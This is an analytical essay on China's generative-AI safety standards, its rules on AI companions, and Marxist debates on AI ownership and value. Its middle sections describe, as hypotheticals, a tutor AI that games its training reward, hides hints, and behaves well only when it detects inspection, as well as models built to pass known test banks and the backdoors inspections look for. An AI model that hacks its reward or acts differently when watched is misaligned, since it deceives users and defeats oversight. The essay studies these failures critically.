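The main legal text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023. The measures require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, prosperity, democracy and freedom. Article 17 also requires a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people.

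*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national standards agency's committee TC260, gives providers something more concrete to assess against than twelve abstract nouns. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes the document, numbered TC260-003, as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but regulators use it when they register services. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which have to pass its tests, helped draft it, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

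Both documents list the same 31 risks in training data and generated content:

- eight kinds of content that violate the core socialist values, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information";
- nine kinds of discrimination, by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or anything else;
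- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to someone's physical or mental health;
- two failures of quality, inaccurate content and useless content, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information or automatic control.

The list defines the core socialist values only by what violates them. Democracy and freedom are among the twelve values, but none of the eight items concerns a model that argues against either. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2024 document, notes that some of the risks, such as biased algorithms and leaked personal data, are familiar internationally, while others are specific to China's censored internet.

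Three tests of the model's answers follow from the list, with the same minimum numbers in both documents.

| What the test covers | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
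| Questions the model should answer | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

In the test of all 31 risks, human reviewers check one sample, and software checks another using keywords or a classification model (a program trained to sort content into categories). Each sample must score at least 90 percent. The 2025 standard gives that threshold in its main text and the refusal rates in an appendix of reference methods.

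The bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. The model has to discuss these subjects without producing any of the content on the list.

The standards also cover training data. Developers must reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 percent must be clean. Developers also update a library of at least 10,000 keywords every week and the question banks every month. Under the 2024 document, a provider may run the whole assessment itself, but its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report.

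### What a 90 percent pass rate allows

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. Because the threshold applies to the sample as a whole, those answers may all concern the same few subjects. The smallest permitted question bank needs only 50 questions on gender discrimination, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave a sexist answer to all 25 and made no other mistake would score 97.5 percent.

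The refusal test adds only a little protection. Its question bank needs 20 questions on gender discrimination, and about 12 of them would appear in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would again pass, with a refusal rate of 96 percent, so the score by itself doesn't rule out a serious fault in one area. A sensible company still wouldn't rely on this leeway, since one notorious answer can cause it trouble whatever its score.

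Rare faults are even harder to find. If a model goes badly wrong on one question in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one, and one bad answer wouldn't change the result. With millions of users, the same fault would appear every day. The test is better suited to common faults on subjects that regulators already worry about, and it probably finds many of those.

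Developers can also train a model to pass the test. The 2025 standard recommends that they keep a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and test the model again. This is ordinary engineering, but the model may get better at answering those questions without getting much better at handling the wider risks they represent. No clause requires the questions used in training to differ from those used in the assessment. Monthly updates to the questions help if the new ones are more than rewordings of the old ones.

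The translators of the 2025 standard, also at the Georgetown center, have a different reason for doubting that the scores will mean much. They are unsure whether regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Rules for AI companions

New rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover more than individual answers. The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, they apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions and virtual relationships as examples, and also mentions safety assessments,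 measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users.

Some of the rules still concern content. Article 8 bans material that encourages or glorifies suicide or self-harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that, for minors, the rules also ban content that could encourage unsafe behavior, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits.

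Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue in *The Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction and the Limits of Compliance* that regulators used to concentrate on how algorithms perform and whether content is lawful, and have now begun to address how human-like AI affects people's minds, behavior and relationships. They point to a companion measure of 2 April, in which ten departments turned general principles of AI ethics into review procedures that others can check.

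The change matters because an AI companion can do harm without producing a forbidden sentence. "Stay and talk a little longer" is a harmless message on its own. But if a lonely man receives it every night for a year and stops seeing his friends, the harm lies in the pattern. A test that grades answers one at a time would miss it. Measures against addiction are more likely to address it because they deal with use over time.

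The rules also apply whatever the cause of the problem. The company may have instructed the companion to keep users talking, or the companion may have learned to do so because training scored long conversations more highly. In the second case, the rules would limit the damage from an aim that nobody gave the system, even if the regulators who wrote them were thinking only of greedy companies, but only where that aim leads to a harm the rules cover.

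### Deception and self-replication in the standards

None of the 31 risks concerns what an AI system itself pursues. The closest that either document comes to the problem of misaligned agents is a passage in the general provisions of the 2024 document. Under this passage, providers should watch for long-term risks and be cautious about AI that "may have the ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". The same sentence separately mentions people who might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, so TC260 treated deception and self-replication as more than a kind of misuse. The passage is still about abilities rather than aims, since a system may be able to deceive people without having any tendency to do so.

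The passage had little practical effect on the safety assessment because it is in chapter 4 of the document, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore report that its model fully met the requirements without testing it for deception.

The 2025 standard leaves the passage out and doesn't mention deception or self-replication. Officials may still have been worried about long-term risks but thought that a standard for registering chatbots was the wrong place to address them. A separate AI Safety Governance Framework covers those risks.

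Under a requirement added in 2025, developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model and that stays inactive until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, sets it off. A model with a backdoor can give acceptable answers and pass every ordinary test. So can a model with an unintended aim that nobody planted, and some of the same inspection methods might help find both. The Standardization Administration of China doesn't prescribe an inspection method or a minimum success rate, however. Evaluators only check that the company has a technical plan for finding backdoors and has kept records of carrying it out.

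Another clause requires companies to take technical measures to make answers respond better to "the intent of users' input". This is relevant to alignment because it concerns doing what someone intended, but again evaluators check only that the company has taken measures. The standard sets no score that the model must reach.

### A tutor that passes every content test

A hypothetical company builds an AI mathematics tutor to help teenagers learn. Because learning is slow to measure, the company trains the model by rewarding it whenever pupils' scores rise on quizzes that the tutor writes. The model learns to raise the scores by setting simpler quizzes and working through almost identical problems in the lesson before each one. Over a term, the average quiz score climbs from 60 to 90, but the same pupils still score 60 on an exam set by their teachers.

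The company now runs the tests in the 2025 standard, and the tutor gets a perfect score on all of them. The score is correct, because everything the tutor writes is accurate, polite and lawful, and it answers questions about Chinese history as the standard requires. The problem is in how the quizzes relate to what the pupils know, and no single answer shows that. The clause on users' intent doesn't help much either, since a pupil who asked for a quiz got one.

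The listed risk of content that "cannot help the user" mainly concerns services such as medical advice. An inspector would have to stretch it to cover easy quizzes, which do help pupils a little. The standard's requirement that companies accept complaints is more promising, because parents may notice the exam results.

So far, the tutor could just be called badly designed. But suppose the company fixes the difficulty of the quizzes, and the model starts to hide hints in the wording of the questions. The company then has a teacher read some of the quizzes before pupils see them. The model learns to recognize those quizzes and leaves hints out of them, but keeps hiding hints in the rest. That makes it a misaligned agent, like the power-grid system that hid blackouts. It has also learned to tell an inspection from ordinary work, so any test that looks like an inspection becomes less informative.

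Other tests would do better because they look for the reason behind the model's good answers. The company could judge the tutor by the teachers' exam, or compare quizzes that the model expects someone to read with quizzes that it doesn't. Researchers could also study the model's internal calculations to try to find out what it responds to. Each method can fail, particularly if the model gets better at recognizing checks. But the content tests weren't designed to look for that reason at all, and a model that has learned to pass inspections gives the same answers during one as a model that has learned to avoid harm.

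Passing the tests still has some value. They could catch a tutor that told girls they had no head for numbers, which would harm its pupils whatever the tutor's aim. Safety training may also affect more than a model's answers to the questions in the bank. People phrase harmful requests in countless ways, and a model that learns to refuse most of them may become more cautious in general. A good score would then be weak evidence about the model's dispositions as well as its answers. It would be weaker evidence in the tutor's case, because the tutor's unwanted aim came from training that rewarded quiz scores and had nothing to do with refusing harmful requests.

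### Two meanings of value alignment

*Jiazhi duiqi*, or value alignment, can mean that a model's output conforms to a chosen set of values. The Chinese content standards test for this, and it is also the more likely meaning of Xi's line about shaping the values of AI. In AI safety research, alignment more often means that a system reliably pursues the goals people intended, including when nobody is watching and in situations its developers never tried.

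A model can be aligned in one sense without being aligned in the other. The tutor's output conforms to the required values, but the tutor pursues the wrong goal. A Chinese regulator might find the opposite fault in an AI research assistant made abroad. If a user in Shanghai asked it for a sympathetic history of a banned political movement and it wrote an honest, careful one, it would have done what the user intended, but the history would probably include content on the list of 31 risks.

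A system can reliably pursue its intended goals without being good. Software that helps police track peaceful protesters is aligned with what the police intend, and it would also pass the content tests if its reports were accurate and polite. When the user, the company and the state want different things, someone has to decide whose intentions should count, and engineers can't settle that by making the system more reliable. A content standard has an advantage here because it at least states openly which outputs the government will not accept, and people can argue about the list.

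The two kinds of alignment are still connected, because content rules work only if models also follow them outside the test. A chatbot that gave approved answers about Chinese history only when it recognized questions from an official question bank would score 100 percent, but it could give its users different answers. Even a government that cared only about content would therefore need to know what goals its models had learned.

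## Marx's distinction between machines and their capitalist use, applied to AI

Chinese Marxists who write about AI more often look for the cause of a harm in ownership than in how the system was trained. They take this approach from the chapter on machinery in the first volume of Marx's *Capital* (1867), which distinguishes a machine from its *capitalist application*, meaning its use to increase profit.

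### Marx on looms and machine-breakers

Suppose a new loom weaves in five hours the cloth that used to take ten. If the weavers owned it, they could make as much cloth as before and stop at midday. A factory owner has reasons to use the same loom to make the working day longer. The loom earns nothing while it stands idle, and a rival may soon buy a better one, so the owner wants to run it for as long as possible. Because the loom takes less strength and skill to operate, the owner can also hire children to mind it and dismiss any weaver who objects to the hours.

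*Multiple Lessons of Capital's View of Machinery for Understanding AI Applications* (Xiao Feng, 2019) quotes a passage in which Marx contrasts machinery with its capitalist application. Marx writes that machinery by itself shortens working time, makes work lighter, is a human victory over the forces of nature and adds to the producers' wealth, while its capitalist application lengthens the working day, makes work more intense, subjects people to those forces and turns producers into paupers. He concludes that the conflicts arise from the application and not from the machinery.

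This reasoning compares the same machine in two social settings and attributes the different results to the setting. Marx could observe what a loom did for its owner in English factories, but he could only predict what it would do for a society of producers.

Marx also applied the distinction to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He said workers needed time and experience to learn to tell machinery from its capitalist application, and to attack the social form in which people use machines instead of the machines themselves. Xiao thinks that people who condemn AI itself, without asking what kind of society is using it, repeat the Luddites' mistake.

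### The argument extended to AI

The Chinese version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a machine that extends the human mind, as earlier machines extended the body.
2. The benefits and risks of AI come from the way people use it.
3. The mode of production, above all who owns the technology, determines how people use it.
4. The remedy for AI's harms is therefore institutional, and in the end means replacing capitalist ownership with public ownership.

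Xiao, a philosopher at Jiangxi Normal University's School of Marxism, gives the fullest defense of comparing AI with earlier machines, which Xiao says provide "artificial physical power" as a counterpart to "artificial intelligence". A machine breaks a craftsman's complicated movement into simple ones, assigns each to a specialized tool, repeats them at high speed and combines the results. A computer does much the same with a mental task, reducing it to operations on zeros and ones. Xiao infers that AI can beat people at particular tasks but can't surpass their overall ability. When a machine causes a serious accident, people blame careless management and keep the machine, and Xiao recommends the same attitude to AI.

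Yuan Wei, of Sun Yat-sen University, thinks that optimists who point to faster medical diagnosis and pessimists who point to lost jobs both look only at single events and miss the mode of production behind them. In Yuan's view, ownership determines whom AI serves, and a society's values, which also stem from the mode of production, determine which uses people prefer. Yuan explains the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning about human extinction in the same way. Capitalist states have conflicting interests, so they may build intelligent weapons, combine AI with nuclear arms and destroy humanity in a war. Yuan rules out an AI that seizes power for itself, arguing that AI differs in kind from humans.

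Liu Haijun organizes the argument around three "paradoxes", or pairs of opposite results that occur together. In the employment paradox, AI raises output and reduces the work society needs, yet people lose their livelihoods. Liu says that having no work would be harmless if people still had an income, and blames a system in which workers can earn a living only while their work yields a profit. In the equality paradox, total wealth grows while the gaps widen between owners and workers, among workers, and between rich and poor countries. Liu attributes this to capitalist distribution, in which each employer treats wages as a cost to hold down.

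The subjectivity paradox comes closest to the fears of AI safety researchers. AI increases people's power over nature, yet people fear that it will replace or even destroy them. Liu argues that the threat really comes from other people, because companies and states that compete for profit will use any machine against their rivals. Once capital uses AI as a means to profit, Liu writes, the probability of losing control of it "tends to infinity". Liu presumably means that loss of control becomes nearly certain, but gives no estimate or example to support this.

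Wang Shuixing argues that AI will not end wage labor by itself, and that a social revolution has to accompany the technological one. Liu argues that private property has always depended on scarcity: of human bodies under slavery, of land under feudalism, and of machines under capitalism. Liu expects public ownership to become easier to achieve because intelligent production would make goods plentiful and anyone can share scientific knowledge. But the machines that run AI are still scarce. Wang Xingfu (2025) reports in *Technological Breakthroughs and Risk Reflections in the AI Era* that Elon Musk's company xAI used 200,000 Nvidia processors for its Grok 3 model.

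### Why the usual remedies fail, according to Yang Tianyu

Yang Tianyu (2026), in *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, argues that a capitalist government can't relieve the inequality Liu describes for long through measures such as shorter hours or cash payments. Economists have observed that AI shifts income from workers to owners, from less skilled to more skilled workers, and from old industries to new ones. Yang accepts these three "biases" but attributes them to capitalist ownership rather than to the technology itself, and argues that this ownership also prevents each of the main remedies from working.

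Social insurance depends on stable jobs in which an employer pays part of the contributions. AI lets companies split jobs into small tasks and hire people for each one, so the workers whose incomes vary most have the least protection.

A shorter working week could spread the remaining work among more people, but it reduces profit. Yang cites a French proposal to cut the week from 39 hours to 33 and wages by 5 percent, which was supposed to create 2 million jobs. If workers originally spent half the week producing the value of their wages and half producing surplus value, the rate of surplus value was 100 percent. Under the proposal, they would spend about 18.5 hours covering their wages and 14.5 producing surplus value, so the rate would fall to 78 percent. Yang notes that France never adopted the plan. However, France cut its legal week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000, so employers' opposition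 makes the remedy difficult but not impossible.

A basic income, a regular cash payment to every resident, would need higher taxes if AI put very many people out of work. Companies would automate more jobs to restore their profits. More people would then depend on the payment, and the government would have to raise taxes again. Yang gives no figures for how strong this effect would be. It could be weak if the tax fell on land or inheritances, since companies could not avoid it by automating jobs.

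### What "socialist application" means

Chinese authors use "socialist application" to mean that society owns AI, or at least directs it, and uses it for everyone's benefit. Yuan expects this to remove the major risks of capitalist application and leave smaller ones, such as people using AI against each other in personal disputes. Yuan calls these smaller risks controllable and fairly easy to eliminate, and says that China has already resolved the major ones "fundamentally".

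Yang describes the institutions that would make this possible. Chinese citizens collectively own a large amount of state capital, so the government could use the profits from that capital to pay them a basic income with only a small rise in taxes. It could also top up the insurance of people without steady jobs. As evidence that China is moving in this direction, Yang reports that nearly half of spending in the state capital budget goes to social security and other public needs. The official trade union federation has also set up wage consultations at 12 large online platforms, covering 17.8 million workers.

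These are real institutions, but Yang's figures cover what they include, not how much workers gained from them. The basic income is still a proposal, and it does not obviously require socialism: Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a state-owned oil fund since 1982. Yang also cites the economist Thomas Piketty for the view that public wealth has slowed the growth of inequality in China compared with the United States. That supports the general case for public ownership, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

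### The pandemic as a test of two systems

In the 2021 article on the labor theory of value, Wang Shuixing calls the COVID-19 pandemic a worldwide "social experiment" that confirmed how differently the same technologies work in different social systems. Wang writes that some rich capitalist countries let infections climb and still refused strict measures because they put the economy before people's lives, while China's many uses of AI against the virus showed the value of applying the technology under socialism.

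The comparison is very weak evidence about AI. Wang names no AI system and gives no figures for infections, deaths or lives that AI saved. China also closed its borders, locked down cities and tested whole populations, which could explain a low number of infections without AI. An experiment would have to separate the effect of the economic system from everything else that differed between the countries. New Zealand, which is capitalist, also closed its borders and had very few deaths in 2020.

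Japan, a capitalist country with few recorded infections, is an awkward case for Wang. A footnote attributes its low numbers to too little testing. That may be right, but a fair comparison would then have to check every country's official numbers, including China's. The article also appeared too early to cover the whole pandemic. China lifted most restrictions in December 2022, and a huge wave of infections followed under the same social system. At most, the first year of the pandemic showed that the Chinese state could impose strict measures quickly, not that it used AI well.

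### Faults that a new owner inherits

The comparison between AI and a loom is now less apt in one respect. Xiao assumed in 2019 that each AI system does a single job, such as translating or playing Go, but allowed that several systems together might become more versatile. By 2025, Wang Xingfu was describing AI agents that take a general instruction, make a plan, choose their tools and finish the work. Developers choose the data and training goal for such a system rather than writing out its steps as an engineer draws the parts of a loom, and the system forms many of its own procedures.

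A machine can have a dangerous fault whoever owns it, which complicates the claim that risks come from use. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear power station, and no shareholder profited from it. Yet lowering the control rods to shut down the reactor could at first increase its power, and this flaw contributed to the 1986 explosion. Xiao's point about careless management explains why nobody had properly warned the operators, but not why the rods had this flaw. Similarly, even in a state school, the mathematics tutor could have learned to hide hints, because training would have rewarded it for the same quiz scores.

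Marxists have long disagreed about whether machines are neutral. Zhu Chunyan and Gao Qin, in *From Industrial Machines to Interpretive Machines*, trace the neutral view to Soviet scholars of the 1930s, who relied on Marx's distinction between machinery and its application. The Soviet Union accordingly adopted large-scale industry from capitalism, along with Taylorism, an American system for dividing and timing factory work. Many Western Marxists thought capitalism had also shaped the machines themselves. Harry Braverman argued that under capitalism machinery also serves to deprive workers of control over their work. David Noble studied machine tools that follow coded instructions and found that they appealed to companies partly because they reduced the influence of skilled craftsmen, a preference the engineers had absorbed without noticing.

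Braverman and Noble still held capitalism responsible, but their work makes the problem harder to remedy. A state that took over the machine tools Noble studied would also take over a design that left machinists little to decide, and the tools would have to be redesigned to change that. Wang Shuixing grants that the values of the people involved enter data and algorithms, but concludes that an AI system's values depend entirely on who applies it and how.

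A Marxist can reply that design is a use of society's resources. Owners decide which systems to pay for and how long to test them, and a company racing for customers may release an AI tutor before anyone has studied its quizzes. This is the most convincing way to read Liu's claim about loss of control. On this reading, ownership affects how often faulty systems reach the public. But public developers can also rush, for instance to overtake a rival country, and developers who take their time can still make mistakes.

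Wang Xingfu, of Fudan University's center for the study of Marxism abroad, sees the dispute between people who want to accelerate AI and people who put safety first as in some sense one between capitalism and socialism, but Wang's remedy goes beyond a change of ownership. Wang takes seriously the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that a system might alter the instructions people gave it, or stop accepting human control once it became more capable than they are. Wang proposes limiting AI itself if it proves dangerous, and improving existing applications instead of single-mindedly pursuing systems that can match or surpass people. A socialist government would need to adopt those limits just as a capitalist one would.

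### Private companies, public guidance and open source

Many of the companies that develop China's AI operate for profit. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent trade on stock exchanges, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. If private ownership and the pursuit of profit make an application capitalist, then much of China's AI is a capitalist application. Yang partly concedes this, writing that companies in a socialist market economy also seek profit and that AI makes work more fragmented in China too.

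Yang answers that the party can guide capital. If AI caused mass unemployment, for example, the party could order companies of every kind to shorten the working day. The state does restrict what AI companies may do for profit, as the new rules on AI companions show.

But if rules can make a profit-seeking company serve the public, ownership matters less than the argument implies, and a capitalist country with good rules might do equally well. Other facts in the Chinese articles support this objection. Yuan notes that laws now protect children from the factory work Marx described. Yang recalls that working hours fell from 80 a week to 60 and then 40 over two industrial revolutions, in societies where capitalists still owned the factories. Yang credits this to workers' struggles and fears that AI will weaken unions by scattering the workforce. This concern is serious, but it is about workers'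 bargaining power, which varies among capitalist countries and could also be weak in a socialist one.

A defender could say that capitalist governments depend too much on capital to press it as hard as the party can. This is plausible for some governments, but calling one government socialist doesn't prove it. Researchers could check by comparing what AI companies have had to give up in Beijing and in Brussels.

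A different reply is that a company gives up part of its private control over an AI model by making it open source. Wang Xingfu credits DeepSeek's free and inexpensive models with challenging the American monopoly and opening the technology to ordinary users. But Wang also notes that OpenAI began with similar ideals and that Meta published its Llama models. Capitalist companies can therefore choose open source too, and a private company in China can stop publishing its models if secrecy becomes more profitable. Although anyone may copy a published model, few can afford the processors to train its successor.

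Zhu and Gao are also cautious about what sharing can achieve. Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, whom they discuss, hope that people who cooperate through networks will gain the power to resist capital, but admit that capital's logic still partly governs the production of knowledge. Zhu and Gao conclude that capital has led the development and use of machines from the industrial era to the present. They also report the scholar Larry Lohmann's argument that services such as Google Translate draw on their users' unpaid labor. Zhu and Gao are writing about capitalism in the West, but a company that offers a free chatbot in China can profit from its users' work in the same way.

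### Whether any outcome could count against the claim

Someone who accepts the distinction can explain almost any result, and no result can prove authors wrong if they choose what to credit or blame after seeing it. They can blame capitalist application when AI costs people their jobs in Ohio, but credit the technology when it helps patients there. If AI helps patients in Sichuan, they can credit socialist application, and if it harms them, Yuan can call the application "unreasonable" without blaming the system. Wang Shuixing explains even useful AI laws in capitalist countries as a means of prolonging wage labor.

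One Chinese case is particularly hard to fit into Yuan's account. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou restricted the movements of more than 1,000 people by turning their COVID health codes red, to prevent protests over frozen bank deposits. The codes were fairly simple software, but public officials had used a public system against citizens. The city later punished five of the officials. Capitalist countries also punish officials, which weakens any defense of Yuan's account that takes the punishments as proof that socialism corrects its errors.

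More specific claims, such as Yang's, are easier to test. If Yang is right, the profits that Chinese state companies make from AI should reach households as payments or better insurance. Economists could measure whether they do. If the profits grew for ten years and households received no more than before, Yang would be wrong about how the system works, even if the party still had the power to pay households.

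Researchers could test Liu's view of the dangers of AI itself by comparing a state laboratory with a private one that trains the same kind of model in the same way. If Liu is right, the state laboratory should have much less trouble keeping its model under control. Liu could object that the state laboratory still has to compete in a capitalist world, and that the test would be fair only after private ownership had ended everywhere. That objection is reasonable, but it would mean that public ownership in one country can't guarantee the safety of any AI built there now. Yuan's claim that China has already resolved the major risks would then be premature.

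## Whether AI creates value, and what happens to workers

Marx held that employers make a profit because workers create more value than they are paid in wages. If an AI system could create value too, its owner could profit without employing anyone, and profit would no longer show that an employer had exploited someone. Chinese Marxists would then need a new basis for much of their criticism of capitalism. That is why Wang Shuixing says a Marxist can't admit the full replacement of human labor. In *Large Model Production and the Contemporary Interpretation of Marx's Labor Theory*, Huang Zaisheng (2023) quotes Wang's statement, calls the problem a "theoretical dilemma" and reviews several ways out of it.

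### Why Wang Shuixing thinks AI creates no value

Wang begins with a January 2020 ruling by a Shenzhen court that an article generated by Tencent's software was a copyrighted work. Another company had to pay Tencent 1,500 yuan. Wang denies that the ruling made the software a creator of value. In Wang's view, the court only confirmed that the software's owner also owned the article.

Wang's own argument starts from AI's dependence on people, who decide what the software is for and produce the data it works on. An AI system may recombine existing material better than a person can, but Wang regards this as one part of a longer process of human labor. Wang also denies that any factory is truly unmanned, because engineers work in the control rooms and research centers even when the factory floor is empty.

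Those engineers' labor reaches the product through the machine. Zhao, in *Machine Narrative and Its Conceptual Genealogy in the Marxist Context*, explains that a machine passes on its value bit by bit, at the average rate it wears out. Software doesn't wear out, so Wang treats its working life as ending when it becomes obsolete. If a translation system took 10,000 hours of labor to build and translates a million pages before a better one replaces it, it adds a hundredth of an hour, or 36 seconds, to the value of each page.

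Wang's last argument is that AI systems produce goods but don't buy them. If AI put most workers out of a job, only the owners could buy what it made, and they would soon have enough of everything. Yet companies keep adopting AI and selling their goods, so Wang concludes that the source of value can't have changed.

These points show that AI depends on people, which is not enough to support Wang's conclusion. A translator also depends on teachers and dictionary writers, but Marxists still credit the translator with creating value. The point about buyers is weaker still, because the customers that goods need can get money from pensions, dividends or the government as well as from wages. The spread of AI so far shows only that enough people still have an income.

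### The argument in hours

Wang also relies on a passage in *Capital* about the spread of machines through an industry. Marx distinguishes a product's *individual value*, the time one firm needs to make it, from its *social value*, the industry average. He writes that the social value falls to the individual value once machines are in general use.

Suppose that 100 firms each make 100 units of the same product. Each firm uses 80 hours of living labor, and its machines and materials pass on another 20 hours, so a unit is worth 1 hour. Wages take half of the living labor. A firm therefore spends 20 hours' worth of money on machines and materials and 40 on wages, and keeps 40 as profit. Its profit rate is

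$$\frac{s}{c+v}=\frac{40}{20+40}\approx 67\%.$$

One firm now adopts AI. It needs only 32 hours of living labor, but its transferred hours rise to 28 because the AI system took a lot of work to build. Each unit now takes 0.6 hours of labor but still sells for 1 hour, because the other 99 firms set the average. The firm therefore gains 40 hours. When the other firms adopt AI too, the value of a unit falls to 0.6 hours and the gain disappears.

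| Hours per 100 units | Before AI | First firm to adopt | After all firms adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living labor | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Transferred from machines and materials | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Cost of one unit | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Selling price of one unit | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wages | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Profit | 40 | 56 | 16 |
| Profit rate | 67% | 127% | 36% |

A Marxist can argue that the 40 hours came from the other firms, even though the AI system appears to have created them. After the first adoption, the 100 firms together need 9,960 hours to make 10,000 units, so the exact average is 0.996 hours per unit. At that price, the AI firm gains 39.6 hours and the other 99 firms lose 0.4 hours each, for a total loss of the same 39.6 hours.

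The example also explains why firms would replace workers with machines even if profit comes from living labor, a puzzle that Huang Zaisheng takes from the geographer David Harvey. Each firm has reason to automate because the first to do so nearly doubles its profit rate and the last may go bankrupt, but the firms all end up with a lower rate that none of them wanted.

The size of that fall depends on wages. The example assumes a large rise in real pay, because the product is now cheaper and half an hour's worth of money buys two-thirds more of it. If an hour's pay bought only what it did before, the rate would fall to about 60 percent instead of 36. Other industries would also profit, because the goods their workers buy would cost less. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if real wages stay the same, a method that cuts a firm's costs can't lower the general rate of profit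 once prices have adjusted. Some Marxists dispute how he measured profit, but anyone who predicts that AI will ruin capitalism through falling profits needs to address his proof.

### Whether workers become a "useless class"

In the example, three out of every five hours of work disappear. The workers could keep all 80 hours if buyers wanted 250 units at the lower price instead of 100. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Larry Liu, 2025) describes something like this in the early textile industry. Cheaper cloth attracted so many new buyers that factories hired more people, but once customers had all the cloth they wanted, further automation eliminated jobs.

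The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls people whose work is no longer needed a "useless class". Wang considers this a false problem. New needs have created new kinds of work since the Industrial Revolution, and Wang expects human intelligence to grow along with AI, partly through chips that connect brains to computers and to one another. Wang also points out that people still walk even though cars are faster. In Wang's view, the only people AI will make superfluous are those who live off the labor of others.

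The comparison with cars works against Wang's argument, because cars did put most coachmen out of work. Brain implants, if they ever become common, will come too late for a translator who loses her job this year. Wang does say that governments should prepare for unemployment, and expects AI to take over all the work people do to survive, leaving them to work because they enjoy it. But a retired translator who writes poems for pleasure, though still useful, creates no value in Marx's sense because she sells nothing. If most work were like hers, a theory of value would have very little to explain.

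Larry Liu finds that Marx was less worried about permanent mass unemployment than David Ricardo, the English economist whose work Marx built on. Ricardo thought that displaced workers might stay unemployed unless owners spent their gains on hiring, for example on more servants. Marx expected displaced workers to become a cheap reserve of labor that employers would find new ways to use, which would make bad work a greater danger than unemployment.

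The early evidence doesn't settle how AI affects employment. Liu reports that advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by 45 percent between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2023. The American labor force still grew by 4 million by September 2024. But rising interest rates also discouraged technology companies from hiring, and the labor force includes people looking for work, so neither number isolates AI's effect.

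### Marx's Fragment on Machines

In the "Fragment on Machines", Marx wrote about production that hardly needs workers. Italian Marxists later gave that name to a section of his *Economic Manuscripts of 1857–1858*, notebooks he filled a decade before *Capital*. He describes machines as "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", and says their development shows how far general social knowledge has become a direct force of production and how far the *general intellect* has come to control social life. Marx did not coin the phrase "general intellect". Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the Origins of Marx's General Intellect*, quotes an English text that credits cheaper ways of teaching reading and writing with improving "the general intellect of the country".

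Marx expected workers to oversee production instead of carrying it out directly. Once direct labor was no longer the main source of wealth, labor time could no longer measure wealth, and production based on exchange value would break down. Society could then reduce necessary work to a minimum, giving people time for the arts and sciences.

This appears to conflict with *Capital*, where labor alone creates value, however good the machines are. The two texts are easier to reconcile if wealth and value are different things. Wealth is the useful things that people have, and knowledge stored in machines can increase it enormously. Value is the labor those things require. In the worked example, the firms produce as many useful things as before, but the value of their output falls from 100 hours to 60. If the hours kept falling toward zero, wealth could keep growing while value disappeared. Full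 automation would then end the conditions that Marx's theory describes, and a Marxist could accept that possibility without giving up the theory. Wang quotes the same pages of the manuscripts, where Marx describes the breakdown of production based on exchange value, but still treats full replacement as a refutation.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence* (2025), Chen Junkun, a researcher at Fudan University, calls AI the present-day form of Marx's "general intellect." The Italian philosopher Paolo Virno had objected that Marx located the general intellect in machines and overlooked the knowledge, imagination and language of living people. Chen replies that AI now reproduces much of what Virno thought only people could do. Chen expects the hours that AI saves to become extra unpaid labor under capitalism but free time under socialism, where free time would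 replace labor time as the measure of value.

Chen changes Marx's claim here. In the passage Chen quotes, free time becomes the measure of *wealth*, which is reasonable because a society whose members have their evenings free is richer than one whose members don't. But free time can't measure the value of a commodity, because nobody can work out from a whole population's free hours how much more a coat is worth than a shirt.

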